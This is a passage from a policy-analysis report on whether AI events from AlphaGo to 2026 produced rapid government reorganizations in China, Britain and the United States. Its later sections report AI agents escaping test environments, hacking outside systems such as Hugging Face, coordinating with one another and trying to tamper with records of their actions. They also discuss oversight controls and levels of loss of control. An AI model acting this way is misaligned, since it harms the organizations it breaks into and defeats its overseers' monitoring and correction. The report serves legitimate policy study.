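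Much of the other evidence for a causal link comes from two unnamed professors who had advised the government. Quartz reported that they told the *New York Times* the defeats had played a role in the plan. *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (Ding, 2018) reports that they also said AlphaGo made officials reconsider their AI strategy immediately.

Ding nevertheless considers it a myth that China's AI planning began with the 2017 document. The government had included AI in its "Internet Plus" programme in 2015 and in the five-year plan it published in March 2016, the month of the first match. A three-year AI programme followed that May. In February 2017, three months before Ke's defeat, the government added "Artificial Intelligence 2.0" to a list of megaprojects that receive substantial funding. But these policies mostly treated AI as one useful technology among many. *The Chinese approach to artificial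 intelligence* (Roberts, Cowls et al., 2020) describes the 2017 plan as the first national policy devoted to AI as a unified strategy.

*Heading toward Artificial Intelligence 2.0* (Pan, 2016) set out the Chinese Academy of Engineering's AI 2.0 proposal, recommending research in five fields: intelligence based on big data, crowds, several media at once, cooperation between humans and machines, and autonomous systems. The State Council's goals for 2020 list the same five. Ke's defeat cannot explain the plan's research agenda, because the proposal came first. The match against Lee Sedol could have influenced it, since Pan wrote after that match and mentioned the shock it caused. But he presented AlphaGo as one development among several, and Chinese researchers had been working on intelligence based on several media since at least 2008.

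The reorganization was modest. *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* (Triolo and Goodrich, 2018) describes a new office, led by the science ministry, to coordinate the work of 15 other agencies. Three military organizations had seats in it. In November 2017 the ministry also announced a 27-person advisory committee headed by Pan, according to Georgetown University's CSET. The science ministry was relatively small, though it controlled most central research money, and the powerful planning commission kept its own funds and set up its own industry alliance.

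Roberts and colleagues call the plan a "wish list" that encouraged companies and local governments to choose projects. One of the translators quoted in DigiChina's *AI Policy and China* thought it was "not a moonshot". Tianjin had announced a $5 billion AI fund a month before the plan came out. Triolo and Goodrich argued that the government was taking advantage of a surge in private investment, and wondered whether the plan would fade like earlier campaigns for big data and the internet of things.

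AlphaGo probably helped AI rise from one item on a list to a national priority in China, but the evidence that it did more than that is weak. The military ambitions in China's AI plan were not new either. Roberts and colleagues trace them to the "assassin's mace" weapons, meant to offset a stronger enemy's advantages, that Chinese leaders had wanted since the 1990s.

### ChatGPT and the new institutes

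OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. At the time, neither the British nor the American government had an organization whose main job was to test frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models available, but both announced one within a year.

| Response | Date | Days after ChatGPT | Staff or money |
|---|---|---|---|
| British Foundation Model Taskforce | 24 April 2023 | 145 | £100 million to start |
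| Pentagon's Task Force Lima | 10 August 2023 | 253 | Existing staff |
| NSA's AI Security Center | 28 September 2023 | 302 | Not published |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 30 October 2023 | 334 | Existing agencies |
| US AI Safety Institute | 1 November 2023 | 336 | Up to $10 million for 2024 |
| British AI Safety Institute | 2 November 2023 | 337 | The taskforce's staff and money |
| US national security memorandum on AI | 24 October 2024 | 694 | Existing agencies |

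Britain moved first, funding an AI Foundation Model Taskforce that reported directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary. UKAuthority describes it as a response to growing awareness of ChatGPT and Google's Bard. The government copied the design of the 2020 Vaccine Taskforce, including its delegated authority, according to its announcement, *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*.

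The taskforce's purpose changed within months. In April it was meant to help Britain build and use its own models. Akin Gump's *The United Kingdom announces that it will devote £100 million* (2023) summarizes the aim as safe and reliable systems to rival ChatGPT. The initial £100 million was small next to the £900 million for computing that the UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce* mentions. By June, when Hogarth became chair, the taskforce's first priority was safety research.

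ChatGPT made AI urgent for ministers, but later warnings had more influence on what kind of body they created. OpenAI released the much stronger GPT-4 in March 2023. Hogarth himself called for a slowdown in April, and in May the heads of the leading AI companies signed a statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war.

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 gave dozens of agencies more than a hundred tasks. Its strongest provision used the Defense Production Act, as Operation Warp Speed had done, to make companies report on the training and safety testing of models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. Some of the groundwork was older than ChatGPT. In 2020 Congress had ordered the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to write a framework for managing AI risks, and the new AI Safety Institute became part of NIST.

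The defence and intelligence agencies changed less. Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks created Task Force Lima to examine possible military uses of generative AI, which produces text, images or code. The task force belonged to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which had absorbed several older units in 2022, a larger change that came before ChatGPT. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects government networks, gathered existing work on AI security into its new centre.

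The memorandum of October 2024 made the AI Safety Institute the main government contact for companies that volunteered their models for testing, and gave the NSA's centre responsibility for classified tests of the models' hacking abilities. Neither the American nor the British institute could stop a company from releasing a model. The British institute had recruited more than 30 technical staff by May 2024, which was a lot for a government to hire in a year but few compared with the companies they were examining.

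### What survived

President Trump revoked Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office and 448 days after Biden signed it. Three days later he signed Order 14179, which called for "global AI dominance". According to the legal text reproduced on CustomsMobile, the new order required officials to review everything done under Biden's order and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy. Biden's order had called for the national security memorandum, so the review covered that too.

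The American institute survived, but in June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Its new mission stressed voluntary standards, American competitiveness and the assessment of foreign models, but it kept testing for risks from hacking and from biological and chemical weapons. Congress had never written the institute into law, so the administration could have abolished it. It may have lasted because both administrations, regardless of their views on the word "safety", needed someone who could test models.

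Task Force Lima, a temporary body, closed as planned in December 2024, before Trump returned to office. The Pentagon replaced it with a group that had about $100 million over two years to put generative AI into use quickly. The NSA's centre was still publishing security guidance in 2025.

Britain's AI Safety Institute also changed its name, becoming the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. In a letter to a parliamentary committee, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle (2025), said the new name better reflected its work on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would no longer focus on bias or freedom of speech, and it gained a team to study criminal misuse with the Home Office. eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety* calls the change a significant departure from the original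 mandate.

That is true of the work on social harms but less true of the most extreme risks, because Kyle's statement to Parliament still warned that danger might come from "the models themselves" (Parallel Parliament, 2025). The institute kept its staff and most of its research.

Britain has since created another prime minister's AI taskforce, led by the scientist Lord Vallance. The UK government's *AI to power change at the heart of government* claims that this puts AI at the centre of government for the first time, although the 2023 taskforce also reported directly to the prime minister.

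### DeepSeek R1 and the market fall

The order of events in January 2025 matters because people often credit R1 with decisions that came before the alarm:

- On 20 January DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released R1, a model trained to reason through a problem before answering. Trump revoked Order 14110 the same day.
- On 23 January Trump signed Order 14179.
- On 26 January Marc Andreessen, an American technology investor, called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment".
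- On 27 January American technology shares lost about $1 trillion in value. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI, fell 17 per cent, as Engelsberg Ideas' *China’s AI Sputnik moment is not what it seems* recounts.

Order 14179 did not mention DeepSeek or China. Republicans had promised in their 2024 platform to repeal Biden's AI order, so the three days of news about R1 before Trump signed his order can explain very little of it.

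The cost figure that alarmed investors was also old, having appeared in DeepSeek's December paper on V3, the model from which the company built R1. DeepSeek reported using 2.788 million hours of chip time at an assumed rent of $2 an hour, or about $5.6 million. This covered only the final training run and left out salaries, failed experiments and the purchase of the chips. DeepSeek later put the cost of the extra training for R1 at $294,000, excluding V3 and earlier research.

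Commentators often compared this partial figure with the much larger budgets of American companies. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin repeats the claim that DeepSeek matched OpenAI's and Anthropic's models at a tenth of the cost. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued that V3 came close to American models that were seven to ten months older, and that the cost of a given level of ability was already falling about fourfold a year. On that trend, matching a $30 million model seven to ten months later would cost between $9 million and $13 million. DeepSeek's figure is below that range, but by a factor of about two rather than ten. Amodei runs a competitor and wanted stricter limits on chip sales to China, so he had reasons to play down DeepSeek's success.

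R1 was closer to the frontier in reasoning, performing about as well as OpenAI's o1, which had been first shown four months earlier, in September 2024. The World Economic Forum (2025) wrote that DeepSeek's models equalled and sometimes surpassed American ones. An article in American Affairs argued that the technical advances were overstated but that the reaction exposed American complacency about China. In late 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are Chinese. They are still some months behind the strongest released American models, and American laboratories have better unreleased ones.

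### What Washington did after R1

Trump called DeepSeek a wake-up call for American industry. His government did not create a new agency in response, and it both tightened and loosened limits on chip exports. In April 2025 it required licences for the H20, a chip Nvidia designed for China. In May it abandoned the worldwide limits on AI chips that Biden had issued a week before R1's release. In July it decided to let H20 sales resume, and in December Trump agreed to sales of the more powerful H200.

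People drew opposite lessons from R1, which helps explain why there was no clear response. Some concluded that export controls might be useless, because a Chinese company had built such a model despite them. Others concluded that the controls might have come too late, because DeepSeek had trained V3 on chips that Nvidia sold legally in China until the United States tightened its rules in October 2023. The House committee on competition with China favoured the second view. In April 2025 it reported that DeepSeek sent Americans' data to China and had probably copied abilities from American models. It recommended stricter controls, but its report did not transfer any money or authority.

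The administration also had ready-made plans to draw on. In November 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China had recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. The Special Competitive Studies Project's *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)*, a memo from January 2025 that cites DeepSeek's V3 but not R1, proposed several such programmes. It called for a steering committee like the one Vannevar Bush led in 1940 and a computing centre on a military base, run by a general as in Operation Warp Speed. The administration did not adopt this design.

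The administration published its main document, the AI Action Plan, on 23 July 2025. Order 14179 had required the plan within 180 days, and it was one day late. The day it came out, Trump also signed orders to speed up permits for data centres and to promote exports of American AI technology. The plan would have existed without DeepSeek, but DeepSeek may have influenced some of its contents, especially the support for American open-weight models and the instruction to examine Chinese models for political bias.

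On 24 November 2025, 308 days after R1's release, Trump launched the Genesis Mission, ordering the Energy Department to link its national laboratories' data, supercomputers and scientists in a single system for AI research that would include robotic laboratories. Collins (2025) reports in *Trump Signs EO Establishing Genesis Mission to Bolster AI Use* that the official reasons were that scientific progress had slowed and fewer new drugs were winning approval despite rising research budgets. Energy Secretary Chris Wright invoked the Manhattan Project and Apollo, but unlike the Manhattan Project, Genesis began with existing laboratories and no large new fund. Competition with China was part of the background, but none of the stated reasons points to R1.

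Supporters of a policy can cite an event like R1 even if it didn't change their minds. Samm Sacks, a specialist on Chinese technology policy, says in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* that people in Washington can get anything done by attaching the word "China" to it. Birkland's theory predicts that supporters will use such events to revive old proposals. In July 2026, *China's Sputnik moment* (Siskind, 2026) was still comparing a Chinese AI model to the Soviet satellite.

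### The six conditions

The table codes the three events on the same six conditions as the earlier cases. The number of days is counted from each event to the first formal step it could plausibly have prompted.

| Event and change | Public | Cause | Failure | Plan | Leader | Means | Days | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo: Chinese AI plan | Y | Y | N | P | Y | Y | 492 | Borderline |
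| ChatGPT: British taskforce and institute | Y | Y | N | P | Y | Y | 145 | Borderline |
| ChatGPT: US orders and institute | Y | Y | N | P | Y | P | 253 | Little |
| DeepSeek R1: US response | Y | N | P | P | N | Y | None clear | Little |

The two borderline results depend on how much change counts as substantial. China set a new national priority but transferred little authority, and Britain created a real but small organization. R1 is rated N for "Cause" because officials never agreed on what it had revealed about export controls, and N for "Leader" because Trump had chosen his AI policy before the market fell.

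Leaders in China, Britain and the United States backed the responses to AlphaGo and ChatGPT, yet the changes were smaller than those after Sputnik or the September 11 attacks. This is further evidence that a leader's support is not enough to produce a large reorganization. The changes may have been smaller partly because AlphaGo and ChatGPT did not show that a ministry or agency had done its job badly. Leaders therefore had little reason to transfer power from one to another. They could respond by creating coordination offices and testing institutes and by giving instructions to existing agencies, which few officials had reason to resist.

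The AI institutes' small start does not rule out a large effect later. Britain's taskforce took about as long to set up as ARPA, which also started small and became important only after it lost its first mission. The institutes have also had to change their missions early, and the ten-year test of whether they last will not come until 2033.

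## How hacking-capable models and public alarm led to new US orders and a task force in 2026

On 2 June 2026, about 16 months after revoking Biden's AI order, President Trump signed an order asking AI companies to show the government their most capable models early. By then Anthropic had built a model that was alarmingly good at finding flaws in software. More measures followed in the autumn, after several companies disclosed that their models had got into outside systems without permission.

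### Mythos and the cancelled signing

Anthropic announced the model, Claude Mythos, in April 2026. It seemed able to find vulnerabilities (programming mistakes that can let an intruder in) in software all over the world. Defenders can use that ability to repair their systems and attackers can use it to break in, so who gets such a model first matters a great deal. Anthropic gave Mythos only to a small group of partners, including large technology companies and banks. Newsday reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, the outgoing chair of the Federal Reserve, soon called Wall Street's chief executives to an urgent meeting about it. At the time, the administration was in a legal fight with Anthropic over a Pentagon contract.

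An American company built Mythos, so it was less like Sputnik than like the MAUD Report of 1941, which showed officials what had become possible and left them to worry about who else would achieve it. Unlike the MAUD Report, Mythos was public knowledge.

Officials in Washington considered licensing, which would have let the government stop a company from releasing a model. The order that reached Trump in May was much milder, a request for up to 90 days of early access. Trump called off the signing on 21 May, after the White House had already invited AI executives, according to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026). He told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects of it" and feared the order could have been "a blocker" to the American lead over China (The Washington Times, 2026).

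He signed a nearly identical order 12 days later. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) identifies two changes to the part on frontier models. The new order shortened the 90-day period to 30 days, though some people in the industry had wanted 14, and added the Secretary of Commerce to the officials whom the lead agencies had to consult.

### What Order 14409 asks for

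The text of the order, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks, until 1 August to set up the following process:

- The agencies develop a classified benchmark, a set of tests that measures how good a model is at hacking.
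- The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
- A company with such a model can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
- The company and the government can choose those partners together.

All of this is voluntary for the companies. The order states that nothing in this part authorizes mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. The heise online article *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else* describes the arrangement as 30 days of exclusive government use before a model reaches the market. This overstates the arrangement, since a company can offer fewer days or none.

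The cut from 90 days to 30 may also matter less than those arguing over it think. The 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model, and the order sets no limit on how long they can have it before the public does. If a software company needs 45 days to fix a flaw and get the fix to its customers, 30 days alone would be too short, but another 60 days of partner access would give defenders 90 days in all. A shorter first stage could help, because private companies write most of the software that needs fixing and would get the model sooner.

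When flaws can be found faster, several teams may scan the same program while nobody looks at another, and maintainers may receive more reports than they can handle. The order therefore told the Treasury to form a clearinghouse with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure by 2 July. The clearinghouse was to divide up the scanning, check that reported flaws were real, and decide which repairs should come first. The Treasury is an unusual choice to lead this work, but it was probably chosen because Bessent was involved early and the banks were exposed.

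The order provided no new money. It directed the White House budget office to find out whether existing grant programmes had money available, and the only cost it assigned was for publishing the order, which the Pentagon was to pay. It also directed OPM, the federal personnel office, to expand cybersecurity hiring through the US Tech Force. Under that programme, which began in late 2025, nearly 30 companies were to lend the government about 1,000 employees for two years each.

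### The national security memorandum

Later in June Trump signed a memorandum on AI in the armed forces and intelligence agencies, replacing Biden's from October 2024. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* summarizes the new memorandum's main instructions. Agencies were to adopt the most advanced models quickly and from more than one supplier, build high-security computing centres, and set up a reserve of outside experts. The Pentagon was to update its rules on autonomous weapons.

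Another provision directs agencies to make sure that, without prior approval, no company can disable, weaken or alter an AI system the military depends on. The White House complained that Biden's policy had left the armed forces dependent on single suppliers. The dispute with Anthropic is a likely reason for both concerns, though the summary does not name the company.

The memorandum mostly concerns the government's own use of AI. Only Order 14409, which concerns what others might do with AI, responds directly to the danger that Mythos revealed. The military's adoption of AI was already well under way, and in May the Pentagon had announced agreements with eight companies to put their systems on its classified networks.

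### September's warnings

The second round began with people inside the AI companies. In September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10 per cent, though he judged current models to be low-risk. *AISN #81* (2026), a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, reported both statements and said that public attention to AI risk had surged. Polls would be a useful check on that claim, because the center campaigns on AI risk and because politicians and journalists badly overestimated public alarm after Sputnik.

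Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a coordinated slowdown so that companies could evaluate new models properly. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI supported him. By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also resigned and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls.

The warnings were taken more seriously because models had already caused incidents outside the laboratory. Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organizations' systems without authorization (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). OpenAI and Meta had also disclosed test incidents. On 29 September the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal warnings months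 before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

### From an "AI Force" to an accord

On 21 September Trump suggested creating an AI Force, which he compared to the Space Force (Graham 2026, *Trump floats creating an ‘AI Force’*). A new service would have needed a statute and would have been a reorganization on the scale of 1947 or 2019.

Eight days later he signed something far lighter, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, with the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. The accord asks companies that train and deploy frontier models to have four layers of control:

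- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour, including whether it hacks into systems it was not meant to enter;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an outside auditor or evaluator that checks them again;
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of the others.

The layered design makes sense because the people who run a control are badly placed to notice that it has failed. But the accord has no legal force. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies for policing themselves. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety. The accord mentions that laws or regulations might eventually be sensible but proposes none.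 Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

Trump also signed an executive order that day telling federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", and he asked Congress to put the new term into law. *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026) reports that some experts consider the term more aspirational than accurate. In November the Pentagon renamed its AI office to match. *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (Military AI, 2026) notes that the office's mission, programmes and requests for bids stayed the same.

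### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force, a committee of officials who keep their other jobs. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it. Riley (2026), in *Trump launches Super Intelligence Force with Jay Clayton as AI czar*, lists three vice-chairmen: Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC); Scott Kupor, director of OPM; and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer. Vance, Bessent and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth are members, and Sacks and former Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice advise from outside government. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

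Under its charter, the task force is to plan how to deal with threats from AI but also prevent "overregulation and regulatory capture". Clayton had already rejected the slowdown that Amodei proposed, telling the *Wall Street Journal* that "the risk of not being first is high". Trump said the group would consult consumers, religious organizations and AI companies, among others, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

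Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, first reported that the Force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on 15 October. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) describes its other decisions. The president's science advisers will write a report on the risks in cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". Michael will build a system for AI companies to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and similar problems. Clayton and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, will lead a working group on the accord. The members did not discuss new laws or rules.

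The Force has 120 days to report on the technology's risks and opportunities and to recommend how agencies can respond better with the powers they already have. The deadline is 1 February 2027 counting from the announcement, or 12 February counting from the charter. In early December Frances Townsend, a former homeland security adviser to George W. Bush, was still writing about what the group might achieve. She thought it had a chance to strengthen national security (*White House's New SI Force Should Be Used To Win*, RealClearPolitics, 2026).

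The Force's leaders had already faced a case. On 9 October Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. A test model had submitted visa applications. The leaders then warned AI companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or "inadequate corrective action".

### A planned command, a request from the NSA and a British committee

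At the end of September, Defense One reported that Hegseth intended to create an Autonomous Warfare Command. It would be the largest military change of the autumn, but it is still only a plan. A command with its own forces and budget would be a full reorganization, unlike anything else the administration announced that month. It would have little to do with hacking-capable models or with the warnings from Anthropic and OpenAI.

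In early December the *New York Times* reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secret. The NSA also wanted them to leave further work to a small team that would coordinate with it. The companies had told the government about weaknesses they had discovered, which they say pose no immediate threat to the public. In a joint statement on 5 December, they announced no pause. They said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards so that their models would not help anyone develop new attacks.

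The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser favours careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research, because nobody can assume that such discoveries will stay in one country or a few laboratories (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*, 2026). The MAUD Committee had reasoned similarly about German physicists. The NSA, which had to ask for any delay, could reply that even a few months would give people time to replace weak systems.

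In Britain, Prime Minister Andy Burnham announced on 30 November that he would chair a new Cabinet committee on AI. He wants other governments to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and he plans to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and independent checks. A parliamentary committee had called for an AI bill in September, but Burnham indicated that international principles should come first, according to Business Quarter. A Cabinet committee can settle arguments between departments, but it does not run programmes.

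### Which steps moved authority, staff or money

| Step | Date in 2026 | Authority | Staff | New money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order 14409 | 2 June | The NSA's director classifies models but cannot stop a release | More hiring through an existing programme | None |
| National security memorandum | June | New instructions for military and intelligence agencies | A reserve of outside experts | None announced |
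| Accord | 29 September | None | None | None |
| Renaming order | 29 September | None | None | None |
| Autonomous Warfare Command | Late September, planned | Potentially large | Unknown | Unknown |
| Super Intelligence Force | 4 October | Coordination only | Officials keep their posts | None announced |
| British Cabinet committee | 30 November | Settles disputes between departments | None announced | None announced |
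| NSA request on cryptography | Reported in early December | None | None | None |

The government acted fast by historical standards. Trump signed Order 14409 no more than 62 days after Anthropic announced Mythos, about half the time it took to set up ARPA after Sputnik. He announced the Super Intelligence Force 13 days after he first mentioned an AI Force. These steps were quick partly because no official lost a post or a budget and Congress did not have to vote.

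Order 14409 made the deepest change by having the NSA's director decide which models belong in a special category. The agency had already been responsible for classified tests of hacking abilities since 2024. The Commerce Department, which houses the AI testing institute, only has to be consulted.

None of the American measures has a statute behind it, so a later president could undo them as quickly as Trump undid Biden's order.

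### How much has changed?

Trump's own record is the best argument that US policy on AI changed direction in 2026. He came back to office promising to remove rules on AI, and within a year and a half he had asked companies to submit their strongest models for government testing. Matthew Ferren of the Council on Foreign Relations calls Order 14409 a good start but says more robust policy needs to follow. In his view, the administration is trying to keep its preference for deregulation while confronting new dangers from hacking.

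Companies may also face consequences for breaking their voluntary promises. The FTC can already act against companies that deceive their customers, which may include those that publicly promise outside audits and then skip them. FTC chair Ferguson is one of the Force's vice-chairmen. The Pentagon, also represented in the group, is an important customer and can take its contracts elsewhere. This gives the companies some reason to heed the Force's warnings, even though it has no powers of its own.

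Much of what happened in September and October 2026 amounted to new names, a promise without legal force and a committee that will write a report. Clayton can set priorities for the intelligence agencies, but he has no authority over the FTC or the Pentagon's weapons programmes, and that autumn he was still trying to regain staff his office had lost. *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) says the Force has to reconcile "fiercely divided Cabinet factions". If it cannot, it may produce only what all the factions can accept.

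The June order looks like a modest but real change, and the autumn measures look mostly symbolic so far. Mandatory incident reports, a budget for the clearinghouse or a statute would be good reasons to revise that judgement. On the six conditions, both rounds resemble the American response to ChatGPT.

| Event and change | Public | Cause | Failure | Plan | Leader | Means | Days | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
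| Mythos: Order 14409 | Y | Y | P | P | Y | Y | 33–62 | Little |
| September warnings: Super Intelligence Force | Y | P | N | P | Y | Y | At most 33 | Little so far |

"Cause" is only partly met in September because the companies agreed that their models had misbehaved, but Amodei and Clayton disagreed about whether to respond by slowing down. "Failure" is marked N because the visible failures happened at private companies, and no US agency was responsible for keeping AI models under control. The two-year limit for a rapid reorganization ends in 2028.

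## What kind of AI event could cause a rapid reorganization

No AI event up to December 2026 led to a reorganization as large as the creation of NASA or the Department of Homeland Security, but a different kind of event might. The main candidates are a rival's public demonstration, an attack that uses AI to kill many people or stop vital services, a model's escape from its developer's control, and a secret expert finding that reaches a leader. Gradual change could also lead to a large reorganization without any single event.

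The table applies the six conditions to each event. The entries are forecasts for the United States, because most of the earlier cases are American. "Leader" is the hardest condition to predict, although it best separated the rapid cases from the others.

| Event | Public | Cause | Failure | Plan | Leader | Means | Form it would favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival's demonstration | Y | P | P | P | Likely | P | Budget surge or national programme |
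| Attack using AI | Y | P | Y | P | Likely | P | More money and power for existing agencies, or a merger |
| Escaped model | Y | P | P | P | Uncertain | P | Task force, then perhaps a regulator |
| Secret finding | N | P | N | P | Uncertain | Y | Classified programme inside existing departments |
| Gradual change | P | N | N | P | Unlikely | P | Change of doctrine, slow growth in budgets |

### A rival's demonstration

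Ben Goertzel, a computer scientist who popularized the term AGI, has long expected an "AGI Sputnik", a demonstration so impressive that governments and companies would start spending heavily to build AGI themselves. Such an event would be public and make existing programmes look slow. People might still disagree about what it meant, as Americans did about DeepSeek R1.

In *IV. The Project*, part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicts that the US government will seem inactive and then act "all at once". He expects it to take charge of AGI and the leading laboratories to merge "voluntarily". He thinks this requires only a couple more leaps in AI like those of 2023, not a Chinese breakthrough.

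A blog review from May 2026, *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, found that most of Aschenbrenner's technical forecasts were holding up but few of his political ones were. The laboratories had not merged, Congress had not provided trillions of dollars, and the government had loosened export controls. Some of his deadlines run to 2028 or later, so he could still be right.

History supports Aschenbrenner's forecast of a sudden reorganization better than his forecast of a merger. In 1942 no company had a bomb programme for the Army to take over. AI companies already own the models, the chips and much of the expertise. Drug companies were in a similar position in 2020, so a national AI programme might look more like Operation Warp Speed than the Manhattan Project, with large contracts and officials inside private plants. An article in Lawfare argues for a third model, the Apollo programme, on the grounds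 that the Manhattan Project is too narrow a model for a competition that involves the whole economy.

RAND has run a series of exercises, called Infinite Potential, to test how officials might react. In each two-hour exercise, players act as cabinet-level officials advising the president. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs in which China starts a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months. In the next turn, an American company says it has reached AGI and asks for government support.

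Players who worried most about falling behind wanted to speed up American work or hinder China's. Those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with China. Players who expected AGI to give its first owner a lasting advantage favoured aggressive measures that would bypass the government's normal procedures. The same demonstration could therefore lead to a crash programme or to negotiations, depending on what the president's advisers already believed.

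### Attacks and disputes over AI's part in them

An attack that killed many Americans would probably meet more of the conditions than any other AI event. Everyone would know about it, and at least one agency would have failed to prevent it. But officials might not agree that AI was the cause.

The school strike at Minab in Iran shows how long a dispute over AI's role in an attack can last. In the US-Israeli war that began on 28 February 2026, Palantir's targeting system, Maven, helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike killed about 120 children at the school. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that officials blamed outdated intelligence, too much reliance on AI and a failure to heed warnings. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. Anthropic's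 chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played, and that a human makes the final decision.

By 26 November, almost nine months after the war began, the Pentagon had not released its findings. In the meantime, the administration told the armed forces to adopt AI faster. The victims were also foreign, which probably reduced the pressure on Washington. After the Belgrade embassy bombing, too, China rather than the United States changed its weapons programmes. Minab is therefore weak evidence of how Americans would react to a similar number of deaths at home, but it does show that AI's role in a terrible event can remain unresolved for most of a year.

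A near miss is even less likely to cause a reorganization. On 21 October 2026 the maintainers of PHP, a programming language used by an estimated 70 per cent of websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. Security researchers had found them with the help of OpenAI and Google models. Word leaked early, and the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites. By 26 October attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable, but nobody had reported a mass attack. The maintainers and website operators had handled the emergency themselves, which gave officials little reason to reassign authority.

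In *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, Sulmeyer (2026) observes that known cyber operations have mostly fallen short of strategic expectations, though he thinks AI may change this. The OPM and SolarWinds breaches did not lead to large reorganizations. An attack that cut off water or electricity and killed people would test the government much more severely than another data theft.

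If an attack did kill many people, most of the new money might go to something other than AI. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten exercises with 119 participants in which the accidental release of an AI-designed virus starts a pandemic. Participants debated whether AI had transformed the biological threat or only added to it, and whether to restrict models or pursue the people misusing them. Their highest priority was better disease surveillance and early warning, which health agencies could run without any new power over AI companies.

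### An escaped model

A limited escape has already happened. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of roughly 1,200 AI agents, which were supposed to work separately. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agents exchanged messages on a makeshift board, gained unauthorized internet access and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents also tried to tamper with records of their actions.

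Revell (2026) reported in *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment and hacked Hugging Face* that the White House first responded by monitoring the situation. Muncaster (2026) reported in *OpenAI* that in August OpenAI itself called the incident a warning shot. The incident added to the alarm that preceded the autumn's voluntary accord and the Super Intelligence Force.

*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) divides such incidents into three levels of severity. A "deviation" causes some harm but falls below the economic threshold that US agencies use for a national-level event. "Bounded" loss of control causes great damage and is hard, but possible, to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as an event can be. The Hugging Face incident looks like a deviation. A bounded event would be far more likely to cause a reorganization, while a strict one might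 leave nobody able to carry one out.

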